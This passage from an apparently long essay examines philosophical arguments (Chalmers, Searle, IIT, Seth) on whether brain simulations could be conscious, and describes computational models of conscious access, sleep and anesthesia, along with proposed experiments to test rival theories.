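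Chalmers replies that people who are badly wrong about their experiences, such as blind patients who insist they can see, have impaired reasoning, while the person in his example reasons perfectly well. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because anyone who doubts that the finished copy is conscious already thinks a system can reason well and still be wrong about having experiences. They would need a separate reason to trust the person halfway through.

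The philosopher John Searle imagined a more disturbing version of fading. The patient realizes they are going blind and wants to scream, but hears their own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers answers that something in the brain would have to carry a new belief such as "I'm going blind," and nothing in this brain can, because every part is still doing what it did before.

Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez question the fourth premise in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia* (2024). According to the abstract on PhilArchive, philosophers should be careful about assuming that only abrupt causes have abrupt effects. For example, a stick bent a little further each time eventually snaps. Chalmers had anticipated such examples and argued that the underlying change is still continuous, so there would be a stage of faded experience, however brief.

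The second premise may be the weakest. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth collects reasons to doubt that a chip could do everything a neuron does. The philosopher Rosa Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, a signaling gas that passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement would have to detect it in an infeasible number of places. Some spikes also seem to protect neurons from a buildup of damaging chemicals, so a neuron's signaling is partly tied to its metabolism. If the replacements changed how the person behaved, there would be less reason to expect their experience to stay the same.

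This objection doesn't refute Chalmers's principle, because the principle applies only to systems that do share the brain's organization. But Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could be true even if only neurons, glia and similar materials can have that organization. In that case, it would never apply to a computer.

A simulation has one advantage over an implanted chip: it can calculate how nitric oxide spreads instead of having to detect the gas. Whether a manageable calculation would be accurate enough depends on scale separation, meaning whether a simple summary can replace the fine detail. Seth describes new measures of whether knowing a system's small-scale details improves predictions of its large-scale behavior, and these might eventually help determine whether such a summary would work for brains.

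Another problem is deciding what counts as a part of a system. Seth cites the philosopher Derek Shiller, who worries that one could find the organization of a brain in a bucket of water by dividing it up cleverly enough. Shiller's solution is to require that a part play its role through its own causal powers. It's unclear whether a simulated neuron meets that standard. CerebroSim can regenerate synapses when it needs them, so some may exist only briefly, as lists of numbers. A functionalist has to decide whether such synapses are parts of the system or only descriptions of parts.

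### Graziano's reasons for expecting conscious machines

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has a different reason for thinking machines could be conscious. In his attention schema theory, awareness is the brain's simplified model of its own attention. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a long review of theories of consciousness, compare this to the model of the body that the brain uses to control movement. His argument has four premises:

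1. To control its attention, the brain keeps a simplified model of what that attention is doing.
2. The model leaves out the neurons and represents attention as a kind of nonphysical essence that reaches out to objects.
3. People believe they have an inner experience because the brain relies on this model, and there is nothing further to explain.
4. A machine with the same kind of attention and the same kind of model would therefore be conscious in the sense that people are.

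Chandaria and colleagues object that this may explain why people say they are conscious without explaining why anything feels like something. Supporters reply that the feeling is an illusion created by the attention model. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, which someone who thinks a toothache is more than a belief about a toothache will reject. If Graziano is right, an accurate emulation would be conscious without any special effort by its programmers, because it would include the brain's attention model.

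### Searle's storm

Searle thought that a brain simulation would leave out what matters most. His argument can be put in three premises:

1. A simulation reproduces the formal pattern of a process, but not its physical powers.
2. The brain produces consciousness through its physical powers, as the stomach produces digestion.
3. A simulated brain therefore doesn't produce consciousness, just as a simulated storm doesn't get anything wet.

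Searle applied his Chinese room argument to a simulation of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined a man opening and closing valves on a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. If the man follows the right instructions, correct Chinese answers come out. Searle thought it absurd that the man, the pipes or the two together would understand Chinese.

Chandaria and colleagues reply that simulating some things produces the real thing. A simulated pocket calculator really adds 2 and 2, and digital currency is real money, though a simulated chicken tikka masala can't be eaten. A simulation keeps the logical steps, which are all that addition requires, but leaves out the wind and water of a storm. Searle's example doesn't show which kind of thing consciousness is, so the argument assumes what it is supposed to prove.

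A follower of Searle could deny that a calculator really adds numbers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes the position that a computer only acts as if it calculates, so even its sums would depend on how people interpret the machine. This position is consistent, but it's hard to see what a calculator fails to do that real addition requires.

Functionalists sometimes answer that a simulated storm would feel wet to a simulated person standing in it. Seth points out that this also assumes the conclusion, because the simulated person can feel wet only if a simulation can have experiences. The storm example still shows that an exact simulation of a process doesn't automatically have all of that process's properties, so functionalists need an argument such as Chalmers's to show that a simulated brain would be conscious.

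### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with the way a system's physical parts affect one another as a whole. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, concluded that computers running faithful simulations of the human brain "would experience next to nothing". Their reasoning has five premises:

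1. Every experience exists for the one who has it, has specific content and is a unified whole.
2. Its physical basis must have matching properties, so the parts must affect one another as a unified whole.
3. Consciousness therefore depends on how the physical parts act on one another, and not on what they compute.
4. The circuits of a conventional computer don't form such a whole, whatever program is running.
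5. A computer running a perfect brain simulation therefore has almost no consciousness.

To find out whether a system is a whole, IIT's supporters calculate what would change if they cut the connections between its parts. Suppose units A and B each copy the other's previous state. Every cut between them makes a difference, so they form a whole. Without the connection from B to A, A still affects B, but a cut from B to A changes nothing. The least damaging cut determines the result, so the pair's integrated information is zero, and IIT treats A and B as separate things.

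Feedback is therefore essential. The amount of consciousness, Φ, is measured in ibits and also depends on how complex the system's causal structure is. Chandaria and colleagues show two six-unit networks. The one in which signals flow mostly in one direction has a Φ of 0.48 ibits, and the one with dense, varied feedback has a Φ of 11,452 ibits.

### Four gates and the computer that simulates them

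Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, tested the argument on a system small enough to analyze completely. They designed a network of four logic gates called PQRS, in which each gate is either on or off and signals loop back. They then designed a simple computer with 117 gates and programmed it to simulate PQRS. The two always produce the same output, but their physical structures are very different:

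| | PQRS | The computer simulating PQRS |
|---|---|---|
| Logic gates | 4 | 117 |
| Forms a single whole | Yes | No, its integrated information is zero |
| Φ | 391.25 ibits | Less than 6 ibits |

The last figure presumably refers to the fragments into which the computer breaks up. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) identifies these as components such as the clock and the memory registers. Their causal structure is unrelated to PQRS and would be the same if the computer were simulating a different network, because a new program changes the memory's contents but not the wiring.

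*Only what exists can cause* extends this result to systems of any size, including a computer that simulates a brain. Findlay and colleagues conclude, a little more cautiously, that a computer could simulate human behavior without human experience, "possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brain".

The example shows what IIT implies, but it isn't evidence that IIT is true. Functionalists can also deny that the two systems are equivalent in the relevant sense. Chandaria and colleagues point out that PQRS and the computer give the same outputs by different algorithms, and most functionalists care about the steps in between. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) partly addresses this objection by describing three systems, each with three units, that have the same outputs and go through equivalent sequences of internal states. One of them still has no integrated information as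 a whole, because its signals travel only from unit A to units B and C. But the three systems differ in which parts affect which, and Chalmers's definition includes those relations.

IIT doesn't require living tissue for consciousness. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as a person. In a talk described in CBMM's *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test*, Koch said that human-level consciousness would require neuromorphic hardware, with circuits physically arranged more like neurons and synapses. But a chip called neuromorphic that used one shared circuit to update many model neurons in turn would presumably break up into fragments, as the 117-gate computer does, and so lack human-level consciousness.

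*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) argues against integrated information theory (IIT) using Chalmers's thought experiment, in which digital equivalents gradually replace a person's neurons. The person behaves the same throughout, but IIT implies that their consciousness dwindles to almost nothing. IIT's supporters therefore have to accept that someone could lose nearly all experience and never mention it.

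### The unfolding argument and the conscious grid

Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued in 2019 that no experiment could support IIT's verdict on such systems. Their "unfolding argument" relies on converting a network with feedback into one without it. Suppose a network of four units runs for ten steps. An engineer could build ten layers of four units, each layer performing one step and passing the result to the next. The new network has 40 units and gives the same outputs, but its signals flow only forward, so it has no integrated information.

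The network with feedback and the one without it would give the same answer to any question about their experiences. If researchers trust those answers, IIT is wrong about the network without feedback. If they don't, they lose their main source of evidence about consciousness, and IIT can't be tested. Doerig and colleagues concluded that theories like IIT are either false or unscientific.

Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues replied that the argument assumes a functionalist or behaviorist view. IIT's supporters start from experience, which each person knows directly, and think they can test the theory on human brains, where reports are generally reliable. If it did well there, they could extend it to computers. This approach is reasonable, and scientists often apply well-tested theories to things they can't observe. But two theories could do equally well on human brains and still make different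 predictions about computers, because there are no unfolded human brains to test. IIT's claim about brain simulations is therefore one of its least testable.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, objected that a good theory should assign a low Φ to things that clearly aren't conscious, whereas under IIT a large enough grid of very simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious, although according to IIT the same gates arranged in a single line wouldn't be. He told Aaronson to "stare at a blank wall", suggesting that the grid's experience might resemble the experience of empty space. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson praised Tononi's consistency but took the conclusion as a reason to doubt the theory.

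Functionalism has strange consequences too. Chalmers accepts that the population of China could have a collective experience if its members passed signals in the same pattern as neurons. He argues that people's intuitions are a poor guide, since it also seems strange that a mass of neurons should be conscious. Tononi can make the same argument about the grid, so strange examples do little to decide between the two theories.

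### Life and metabolism

Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. His case comes down to four premises:

1. In a brain, unlike a computer, there is no sharp division between software and hardware.
2. The contents of experience are the brain's predictions about the causes of its sensory signals, and the most basic predictions help regulate the body and keep it alive.
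3. The work of staying alive extends down to individual cells, which continually rebuild themselves.
4. Consciousness may therefore depend on living matter maintaining itself, which a computer can simulate but doesn't do.

To illustrate the first premise, Seth describes experiments in which Adrian Thompson used a process modeled on evolution to configure computer chips. Some of the resulting circuits depended on how far their components were from the power supply, and others worked only near a certain room temperature. A copy of such a circuit on another chip might not work. Seth thinks evolution may have tied the brain's functions to its material in a similar way.

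The step to the fourth premise is the most doubtful. A brain may need living cells even if consciousness doesn't consist in anything those cells do to stay alive. People also need a heart, but patients with artificial hearts are conscious. Seth could answer that pumping blood is easy to separate from living tissue, but he doubts that a brain's functions are. He considers it "myopic" to treat all of the brain's biological activity as only support for a computation. But even if engineers could never separate a brain's functions from its cells, that might only mean they can't build an accurate replacement.

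Seth thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things, and he doesn't claim to have proved it impossible. He also allows that life might not have to be based on carbon. Chandaria and colleagues, who include Seth, distinguish theories that require the functions of an organism, such as self-maintenance, from those that require a particular material. A robot that had to keep repairing itself might satisfy the first kind of theory but not the second. A brain simulation on an ordinary supercomputer would satisfy neither, since technicians maintain the machine.

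### What experts expect

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), including digital minds researchers, AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were a 90 percent chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 50 percent chance that one would exist by 2050.

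The survey asked about brain simulations separately:

| Type of system | Could have experiences in principle (median) | Will be the first digital mind (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulation | 88% | 15% |
| Machine learning system | 70% | 50% |
| Other, such as neuromorphic or quantum hardware | 85% | 10% |

Respondents' median estimate of the chance that nobody will ever create a digital mind was 20 percent. Brain simulations ranked first as digital minds that are possible in principle, but well behind machine learning systems as the likely first digital mind. One respondent thought neuromorphic systems were better candidates than brain simulations because the case for their being conscious depends on fewer assumptions. Someone influenced by integrated information theory might agree.

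The 88 percent figure probably overstates how confident researchers in general would be. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through groups that study digital minds, and they warn that their sample probably includes too many people who take the idea seriously. They also cite a 2020 survey in which only about 36 percent of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned toward functionalism about consciousness, although it was the most popular view.

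### Using a simulation to study experience

The theories disagree mainly about Markram's hope that a brain model might itself be conscious.

| View | Would an accurate emulation on an ordinary computer be conscious? | What researchers could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers's functionalism | Yes, with the same experiences as the original | Change one neuron and ask the emulation what it notices |
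| Attention schema theory | Yes, in the sense that people are | Find the model of attention and trace how it leads to claims of awareness |
| Searle | No | Study the brain as meteorologists study storms |
| IIT | Almost not at all | Work out the causal structure of the brain it copies |
| Seth's biological naturalism | Probably not | Study the neural activity that goes with experience in living people |

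All five views are compatible with Schons's plan to use a model as a research tool. Even *Only what exists can cause*, which denies that simulated neurons exist in their own right, treats them as a convenient shortcut for working out what exists in a brain. On that view, researchers would use the simulation to learn how a real brain's neurons affect one another, and would calculate Φ for the brain rather than the computer.

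If researchers silenced part of an emulation's visual cortex and it said that the left half of the room had disappeared, a functionalist could count this as an observation about the emulation's own experience. Searle or Seth would treat it as a prediction of what a person with the same injury would say, which researchers could check against real patients. Running the emulation wouldn't show who was right, because it would say the same words whichever view was correct.

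## Experiments on consciousness that brain models allow

Researchers can learn about consciousness from a brain model that isn't conscious, just as they can learn about digestion from a model that doesn't digest food. They have been running such experiments for about two decades, on models far smaller than a human brain.

Besides recording and changing any part of a model, an investigator can repeat a run exactly, or save the state of the network, change one thing and start again from there. If a person misses a faint flash of light, by contrast, nobody can return that person's brain to the same instant and try a slightly brighter flash.

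### Ignition in a small network

Global workspace theory holds that many specialized parts of the brain process information unconsciously and in parallel, and that a piece of information becomes conscious when neurons with long-range connections broadcast it across the brain. In *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, Dehaene and Changeux (2005) built a small network to find out how such a broadcast could start.

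Dehaene and Changeux's network had four levels, from an area that receives the stimulus to the highest area. Each level had two competing groups of 120 neurons, one for each of two possible stimuli, for a total of about 960 neurons. A very short stimulus sent a brief wave of activity up through the levels. If the stimulus lasted longer than a critical time, the higher areas became active enough to send signals back down, which kept the lower areas firing. All four levels then stayed active for 200 to 300 milliseconds. Dehaene and Changeux call this sudden, self-sustaining activity "ignition" and propose that it is how a stimulus enters consciousness.

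They then changed the network to see what ignition depends on:

- When they disabled the connections from higher to lower areas, the first wave remained but ignition never happened.
- When they lowered a setting that stands for wakefulness, the shortest stimulus that could cause ignition rose from about 5 milliseconds to more than 30. At still lower settings, even strong, long stimuli had no such effect.
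- When they repeated an identical 15-millisecond stimulus 100 times, the network either ignited or didn't, with few results in between. The outcome depended partly on where the network was in its background rhythm when the stimulus arrived.

The network sometimes ignited without any stimulus, which Dehaene and Changeux compare to spontaneous thought. They reran one such episode with an added stimulus for the competing group of neurons. The stimulus ignited the network when it came before or after the spontaneous ignition, but during it produced only a brief wave. They suggest that this may be why people absorbed in thought miss obvious things. *Assessing Consciousness* (2005), a summary for general readers, gives the example of walking into a parking meter.

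Real brains show a similar all-or-none split. In *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021) studied people listening for faint sounds. Early brain responses grew steadily with the strength of the sound, but later ones were either high or low. The split remained when people didn't have to report what they heard, so it probably isn't just preparation for giving an answer.

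### Ignition across a monkey's cortex

The 2005 network was too simple to show where in the brain ignition should happen. In *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*, Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2025) modeled 40 areas of a macaque's cortex, using measured connections between them. They represented each area as two excitatory populations and one inhibitory population, without simulating individual neurons.

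The researchers stimulated the model's primary visual cortex for 50 milliseconds. They counted the stimulus as detected if one area of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, kept firing at more than 15 spikes per second. The visual cortex responded almost identically whether or not the model detected the stimulus. When the model detected it, frontal and parietal areas reached about 40 spikes per second after roughly 200 milliseconds and stayed there. Otherwise, these areas fell back to about 5 spikes per second or less.

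A simplified version of the model shows why identical stimuli can have different results. Without a stimulus, the network has two stable levels of activity, near 0 and near 0.5 on the model's scale, with a tipping point at about 0.2. The stimulus temporarily removes the lower stable level, so activity climbs at a speed that varies with random noise. If activity has reached 0.23 when the stimulus ends, for example, it continues up to 0.5 and the network ignites, but if it has reached only 0.17, it falls back to 0.

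Klatzmann and colleagues also used the model to predict how receptors are distributed across the cortex. Excitatory signals act on two main types of receptor, a fast type called AMPA and a slower type called NMDA. The researchers tried many ways of distributing them. With some settings, activity soon died out, and with others, the entire cortex stayed active. Realistic ignition required mostly AMPA receptors for signals traveling up from the senses, and relatively more NMDA receptors for signals traveling back down. From this, the researchers predicted that the share of NMDA receptors should fall from sensory areas to higher ones.

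Receptor measurements from 109 regions of macaque cortex showed that areas higher in the hierarchy had a smaller NMDA share, with a correlation of −0.81. The model could have failed this test, but its passing wasn't a complete surprise because studies of human tissue had already found a similar trend.

### Switching a model from waking to sleep

Ignition models are about whether a particular stimulus becomes conscious, while other models are about how being awake differs from deep sleep, when people are usually unconscious. In deep sleep, the voltages of cortical neurons rise and fall together, producing slow waves that researchers can record with electrodes on the scalp using electroencephalography (EEG).

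Sean Hill and Tononi, the developer of IIT, built an early model of this change to explain how one circuit can produce both waking activity and slow waves. *Modeling sleep and wakefulness in the thalamocortical system* (2005) describes their simulation of two visual areas and the connected parts of the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. According to the Fields Institute's *Wakefulness and Sleep*, the model was based on a cat's brain and had about 65,000 integrate-and-fire neurons and 6 million connections. In its waking state, it responded selectively to visual stimuli with particular orientations.

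In *A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics*, Goldman, Kusch and colleagues (2023) simulated both states across a whole human cortex, with a mean-field model for each of 68 regions. They switched between the states by changing one setting, the strength of adaptation, which makes neurons harder to excite after they have fired. In a waking brain, neuromodulators such as acetylcholine keep adaptation weak.

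With no adaptation, the regions fired irregularly and out of step, with a rhythm near 10 cycles per second like that of a resting, awake person. With strong adaptation, the model went through a repeating cycle:

1. Excitatory neurons fire, and adaptation builds up.
2. Adaptation becomes strong enough to stop the firing, and the regions go almost silent.
3. During the silence, adaptation wears off.
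4. Random input starts the neurons firing again.

This cycle produced slow waves across the cortex. Goldman and colleagues then shuffled the strengths of the connections between regions, which nobody could do to a person. Before the shuffle, regions about 65 millimeters apart had the most consistent timing with each other during sleep-like activity. That pattern disappeared afterward, so the waves depend on the brain's wiring as well as on adaptation.

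The model doesn't match every measurement. *High-Density Exploration of Activity States in a Multi-Area Brain Model* reports that the average correlation between regions rises as adaptation gets stronger, whereas in human functional MRI it falls on the way to deep sleep. This could be because MRI takes an image only about every two seconds, while the model runs in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, but nobody has settled the question.

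### The perturbational complexity index

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) measures how complex the brain's response to a magnetic pulse is. Doctors can use it with patients who can't speak or move. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* explains the calculation:

1. A coil outside the skull delivers a magnetic pulse, and EEG electrodes (62 in that study) record the brain's activity for the next 300 milliseconds.
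2. Software estimates which parts of the cortex produced the signals. It makes a table with a row for each part and a column for each moment, and enters a 1 wherever the response is clearly above normal and a 0 everywhere else.
3. A compression algorithm called Lempel-Ziv counts how many different patterns the table contains.
4. The program adjusts this count for the size of the table and its share of 1s.

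To count patterns, the algorithm reads along the digits and ends a "word" as soon as it has a sequence that hasn't appeared before. Here are two invented responses of 12 digits each:

- Repetitive: 0 | 1 | 0101010101 (3 words)
- Varied: 0 | 1 | 00 | 11 | 101 | 000 (6 words)

A pulse that affects only one spot leaves a table of mostly 0s, which compresses well. A response in which every region does the same thing also compresses well. PCI is high when the response spreads widely and differs from place to place. But a higher value doesn't always mean more consciousness, because a completely random pattern would have a PCI of 1. *Segregated brain state during hypnosis* reports that normal waking values lie between these extremes and that researchers generally take values below 0.31 to indicate unconsciousness.

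Models reproduce the fall in PCI during sleep. Goldman and colleagues stimulated one region of their model for 50 milliseconds and repeated this 40 times at each setting. PCI dropped sharply as they raised adaptation from 40 to 60 picoamperes. *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* provides some support for the mechanism. It reports a similar collapse of PCI in anesthetized rats and evidence that brief silences of neurons prevent complex responses.

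Sacha, Tesler and colleagues (2025), in *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity*, extended the model to anesthetics. To simulate propofol, which makes inhibitory signals last longer, they lengthened those signals from 5 to 7 milliseconds. To simulate ketamine and xenon, which block NMDA receptors, they shortened excitatory signals from 5 to 3.75 milliseconds. They also raised adaptation somewhat in both cases. In 60 runs per condition, PCI was lower in simulated sleep and both kinds of simulated anesthesia than in simulated waking. PCI is also lower in people given propofol or xenon than in people who are awake.

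Ketamine is harder to model. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* explains that people on ketamine can be unresponsive and still have experiences, much as in dreaming sleep, so a model that gives ketamine the same low PCI as propofol misses a difference that matters for consciousness. Sacha and colleagues did reproduce another difference between the drugs. In both their simulation and human scans, activity follows the brain's physical wiring more closely under propofol than in waking, but not under ketamine.

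### Waking a sleeping model

In *Awakening*, Deco, Cruzat and colleagues (2019) asked where one would have to stimulate a brain to move it from deep sleep to waking. They fitted one model of 90 brain regions to functional MRI scans of awake people and another to scans of the same people in deep sleep. They described each state by how often the brain was in each of three recurring patterns of activity.

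Deco and colleagues then stimulated 45 pairs of regions in turn, one in each half of the brain, at many strengths. For most pairs, making the regions oscillate more strongly moved the sleeping model toward the waking mix of patterns. Moving the waking model toward sleep required stimulation that made regions noisier. This stimulation had to be several times stronger and worked for fewer pairs. They conclude that the model is easier to wake than to put to sleep, although the two kinds of stimulation are hard to compare.

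"Awakening" here means only a change in the mix of scan patterns, and the same stimulation might not wake a person. Deco and colleagues point out that electrical stimulation of living cortex excites neurons briefly and then inhibits them for much longer, which can stop signals from spreading. The model is more useful for narrowing down the options for stimulation, since no patient could undergo so many trials.

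### Models of patients

Severe brain injury leaves some people with a disorder of consciousness. Patients in an unresponsive (or vegetative) state are awake at times but show no signs of awareness, while minimally conscious patients show limited but clear signs. *Re-awakening the brain* applies the method of Deco and colleagues to these disorders.

Other researchers are building models of individual patients. In *A Virtual Clinical Trial of Psychedelics to Treat Patients*, researchers fitted models to each patient's scans and simulated the effects of LSD and psilocybin. In the models, the drugs moved brain activity closer to the boundary between order and chaos, more so for minimally conscious patients than for unresponsive ones. No patient took either drug, so the result is a reason to run a real trial, not evidence that the treatment works. In *Individualised electrophysiological neural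 field models for the assessment of thalamocortical function*, Lín, Tewarie and colleagues (2026) used individual models to assess how the thalamus and cortex work together in patients from several hospitals.

In *Recovery from disorders of consciousness*, Achilli, Cautru and colleagues (2026) investigated why 5 to 7 percent of patients with these disorders improve when they take the sleeping pill zolpidem, even though it strengthens inhibition in the brain. The researchers built a workspace network of just 149 neurons and trained it to see a digit, hold it in memory for a fraction of a second and signal whether it was even. The trained network scored about 0.94, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

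They then disabled some of the neurons and strengthened the remaining inhibitory connections to imitate the drug:

| Damage | Score without the drug | Best result with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 86% of inhibitory neurons, spread throughout | 0.59 | 0.73, with inhibition 70% stronger |
| 71% of inhibitory neurons, in one area | Not given | 0.68, with inhibition 10% stronger |
| Moderate or large loss of excitatory neurons, or of both types | As low as chance | No substantial recovery |

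This suggests that zolpidem helps patients who have lost too much inhibition, which doctors could check with brain scans. But the evidence from the model is fairly weak. The p-values for the two recoveries are 0.015 and 0.048, both above the threshold of 0.0045 that Achilli and colleagues set after correcting for the number of doses they tried.

### The COGITATE test in people

A large experiment on people shows how hard it is to test theories of consciousness without a model that ties them to specific measurements. In the COGITATE project, supporters of global workspace theory and IIT agreed in advance on what each theory predicted and which results would count against it. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, including Dehaene and Tononi, published the results in Nature as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025).

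*Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that 256 people looked at images while researchers recorded their brain activity with functional MRI, magnetic sensors outside the head or electrodes inside it. *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* adds that the researchers used each method on a different group, so a finding that appeared with several methods wouldn't depend on one set of people.

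Supporters of workspace theory predicted ignition in the prefrontal cortex when an image appeared and again when it disappeared, because both events change what a person is conscious of. Ignition didn't happen when the image disappeared. The recordings were sensitive enough to detect it, since other parts of the brain responded clearly at that moment and the same prefrontal sites had responded when the image appeared. Supporters of IIT predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronized for as long as the image was visible, but those areas didn't stay synchronized. The COGITATE team did not declare a winner, and supporters of workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data.

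Workspace theory's failed prediction may not follow from ignition. In the model by Klatzmann and colleagues, activity that has passed the tipping point continues when the stimulus ends. Dehaene and Changeux also gave their network longer stimuli, and they describe activity that lasts about as long as the stimulus, with no second burst at the end. Running the planned experiment on both models beforehand might have shown that the prediction needed an extra assumption, such as neurons that respond specifically when something disappears.

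*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to extend the comparison to monkeys and mice, in which researchers can intervene in the brain much more freely than in humans.

### An experiment for a brain-scale simulation

An accurate brain-scale simulation could help researchers find a way to separate the two theories. Workspace theory links consciousness to ignition, mainly in frontal and parietal areas, and IIT links it mainly to how neurons at the back of the cortex affect one another. The two usually happen together when a person sees something. Researchers would need to disrupt one without the other, and a simulation could show them how:

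1. Build the simulation from a measured wiring map, and check it against recordings that nobody used to build it.
2. Show it a picture so faint that a person would see it about half the time. Choose a run in which ignition occurs, and save the state of every neuron just before the picture appears.
3. Rerun that moment thousands of times, each time adding a small electrical pulse at a different place and time.
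4. Look for a "front pulse" that prevents ignition but leaves the interactions at the back intact, and a "back pulse" that disrupts those interactions but allows ignition.
5. Deliver the same pulses to surgical patients who already have electrodes in the right places. Confirm from the recordings that each pulse had the intended effect, and ask the patients what they saw.

| Pulse | Workspace theory predicts | IIT predicts |
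|---|---|---|
| None | The patient sees the picture whenever ignition occurs | The patient sees the picture whenever the back of the cortex responds as a whole |
| Front pulse | The patient doesn't consciously see it | The patient still experiences it, but may not be able to say so |
| Back pulse | The patient sees it as usual | The experience fades or changes |

The back pulse would be the better test because patients should still be able to report what they experienced. If they described the picture normally while the interactions at the back had broken down, that would count against IIT. If they said the picture had vanished despite full ignition, that would count against workspace theory. The front pulse is harder to interpret, because a patient who reports nothing might have had an experience that never reached the parts of the brain needed to describe it.

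Exact repetition matters in step 3 because a faint picture sometimes fails to cause ignition even without a pulse. In a patient, researchers would need many trials to tell whether a pulse had made a difference, but in the simulation they could compare each run with one that was identical except for the pulse.

At Digital Brain's faster speed, 65 seconds of computing per simulated second, 10,000 one-second runs would take only about seven and a half days. But Digital Brain and CerebroSim both have randomly assigned synapses, so a pulse that worked in either one would probably not have the same effect in a patient.

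The back pulse also has to change the signals that reach the rest of the brain. Otherwise the patient would give the same report whatever they experienced, and the test would have the problem that the unfolding argument describes.

### Whether this research needs a whole brain

Most of the experiments described so far needed very little computing power. None of the ignition, sleep or patient models simulated more than about 65,000 individual neurons, and Goldman and colleagues' model of the whole cortex runs on a standard workstation. *Whole-Brain Models to Explore Altered States of Consciousness from the Bottom Up* argues that states of consciousness emerge from the brain's large-scale organization, which region-level models represent. If so, scientists don't need to wait for a brain-scale simulation to study sleep, anesthesia or coma.

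This is a good objection to the forecast as people usually state it. Researchers could already do this kind of experiment on consciousness in 2005, and the later models improved mainly because they had better data on wiring and receptors. A bigger network with random connections wouldn't necessarily add anything.

But region-level models are better suited to explaining whether someone is conscious than what they are conscious of. A model with one average for all the excitatory neurons in a region can't represent the difference between seeing a face and seeing a house if both activate the region equally. Goldman and colleagues say their model probably isn't suitable for studying the small groups of neurons that are likely to carry such information. The pulse experiment has the same problem because its outcome could depend on which cells near an electrode respond. Researchers could start with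 a detailed model of the visual cortex, but they would also need to model the rest of the brain to find out whether ignition follows.

### When a theory is built into the model

A theory is also hard to test with a model that assumes it is true. Achilli and colleagues based their network on workspace theory and treated success at its memory task as a sign of conscious access. Klatzmann and colleagues chose settings that would make one prefrontal area switch between low and high activity, then used that area's activity to decide whether the model had detected the stimulus. Neither model could have shown that ignition is unrelated to consciousness.

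Such models can still show that a theory's proposed mechanism doesn't work. If Klatzmann and colleagues had found no realistic settings that produced ignition, or if the receptor measurements had come out the other way, supporters of workspace theory would have needed a different mechanism. The researchers fitted only one area, and the measured wiring then caused about 17 areas to switch together. But they acknowledge that disproving their mechanism wouldn't disprove workspace theory. That would require finding people who were conscious of a stimulus without ignition, or who had ignition without being conscious of the stimulus.

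The same simulation can support both IIT and workspace theory. Klatzmann and colleagues note that the areas that ignite in their model resemble a network that others have used as an example of high Φ, IIT's measure of consciousness. Those areas lie mostly in the frontal and parietal cortex, which fits workspace theory better. Supporters of the two theories could analyze one shared model and then, as they did for COGITATE, commit to their predictions before anyone collects new data. A brain-scale simulation built from cell-level measurements would suit this well, because its programmers would choose fewer settings and so have fewer chances to build in the result they expect.

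## What could show that a model is conscious, and the ethics of testing it

Markram thought a precise brain model might be conscious, and that finding out whether it was would itself be an experiment. The blogger Dynomight (2024) explains in *Consciousness will slip through our fingers* why the model's answer might be useless as evidence if we took the obvious approach and asked it.

### Asking the copy

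Dynomight imagines scanning someone's brain, simulating the physics of every neuron, and connecting the simulation to a robot with cameras for eyes and microphones for ears. Someone then asks the robot how it feels. The argument has four steps:

1. The original person would say they were conscious.
2. They would say so because of physical processes in their brain.
3. The simulation reproduces those processes, so the robot says so too.
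4. The robot would say this whether or not it had experiences, so its answer can't show which is true.

A little probability makes the last step clearer. Suppose you think there is a 30 percent chance that an accurate copy would be conscious, and then you get some new evidence:

new probability = 0.3 × C ÷ (0.3 × C + 0.7 × U)

C is the chance of seeing this evidence if the copy is conscious, and U is the chance of seeing it if the copy isn't. An accurate copy of a typical person would claim to be conscious in either case, so C and U are both close to 1 and the probability that the copy is conscious stays at 30 percent. If 90 percent of conscious copies and 10 percent of unconscious ones would pass a test, passing it would raise that probability to 0.27 ÷ 0.34, or 79 percent.

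The first step is true of most people but not all. An emulation of a philosopher who denied that phenomenal consciousness exists would deny having it. Hardly anyone would take that denial as proof that the emulation was unconscious, so it's hard to see why another emulation's claim to be conscious should prove that it is.

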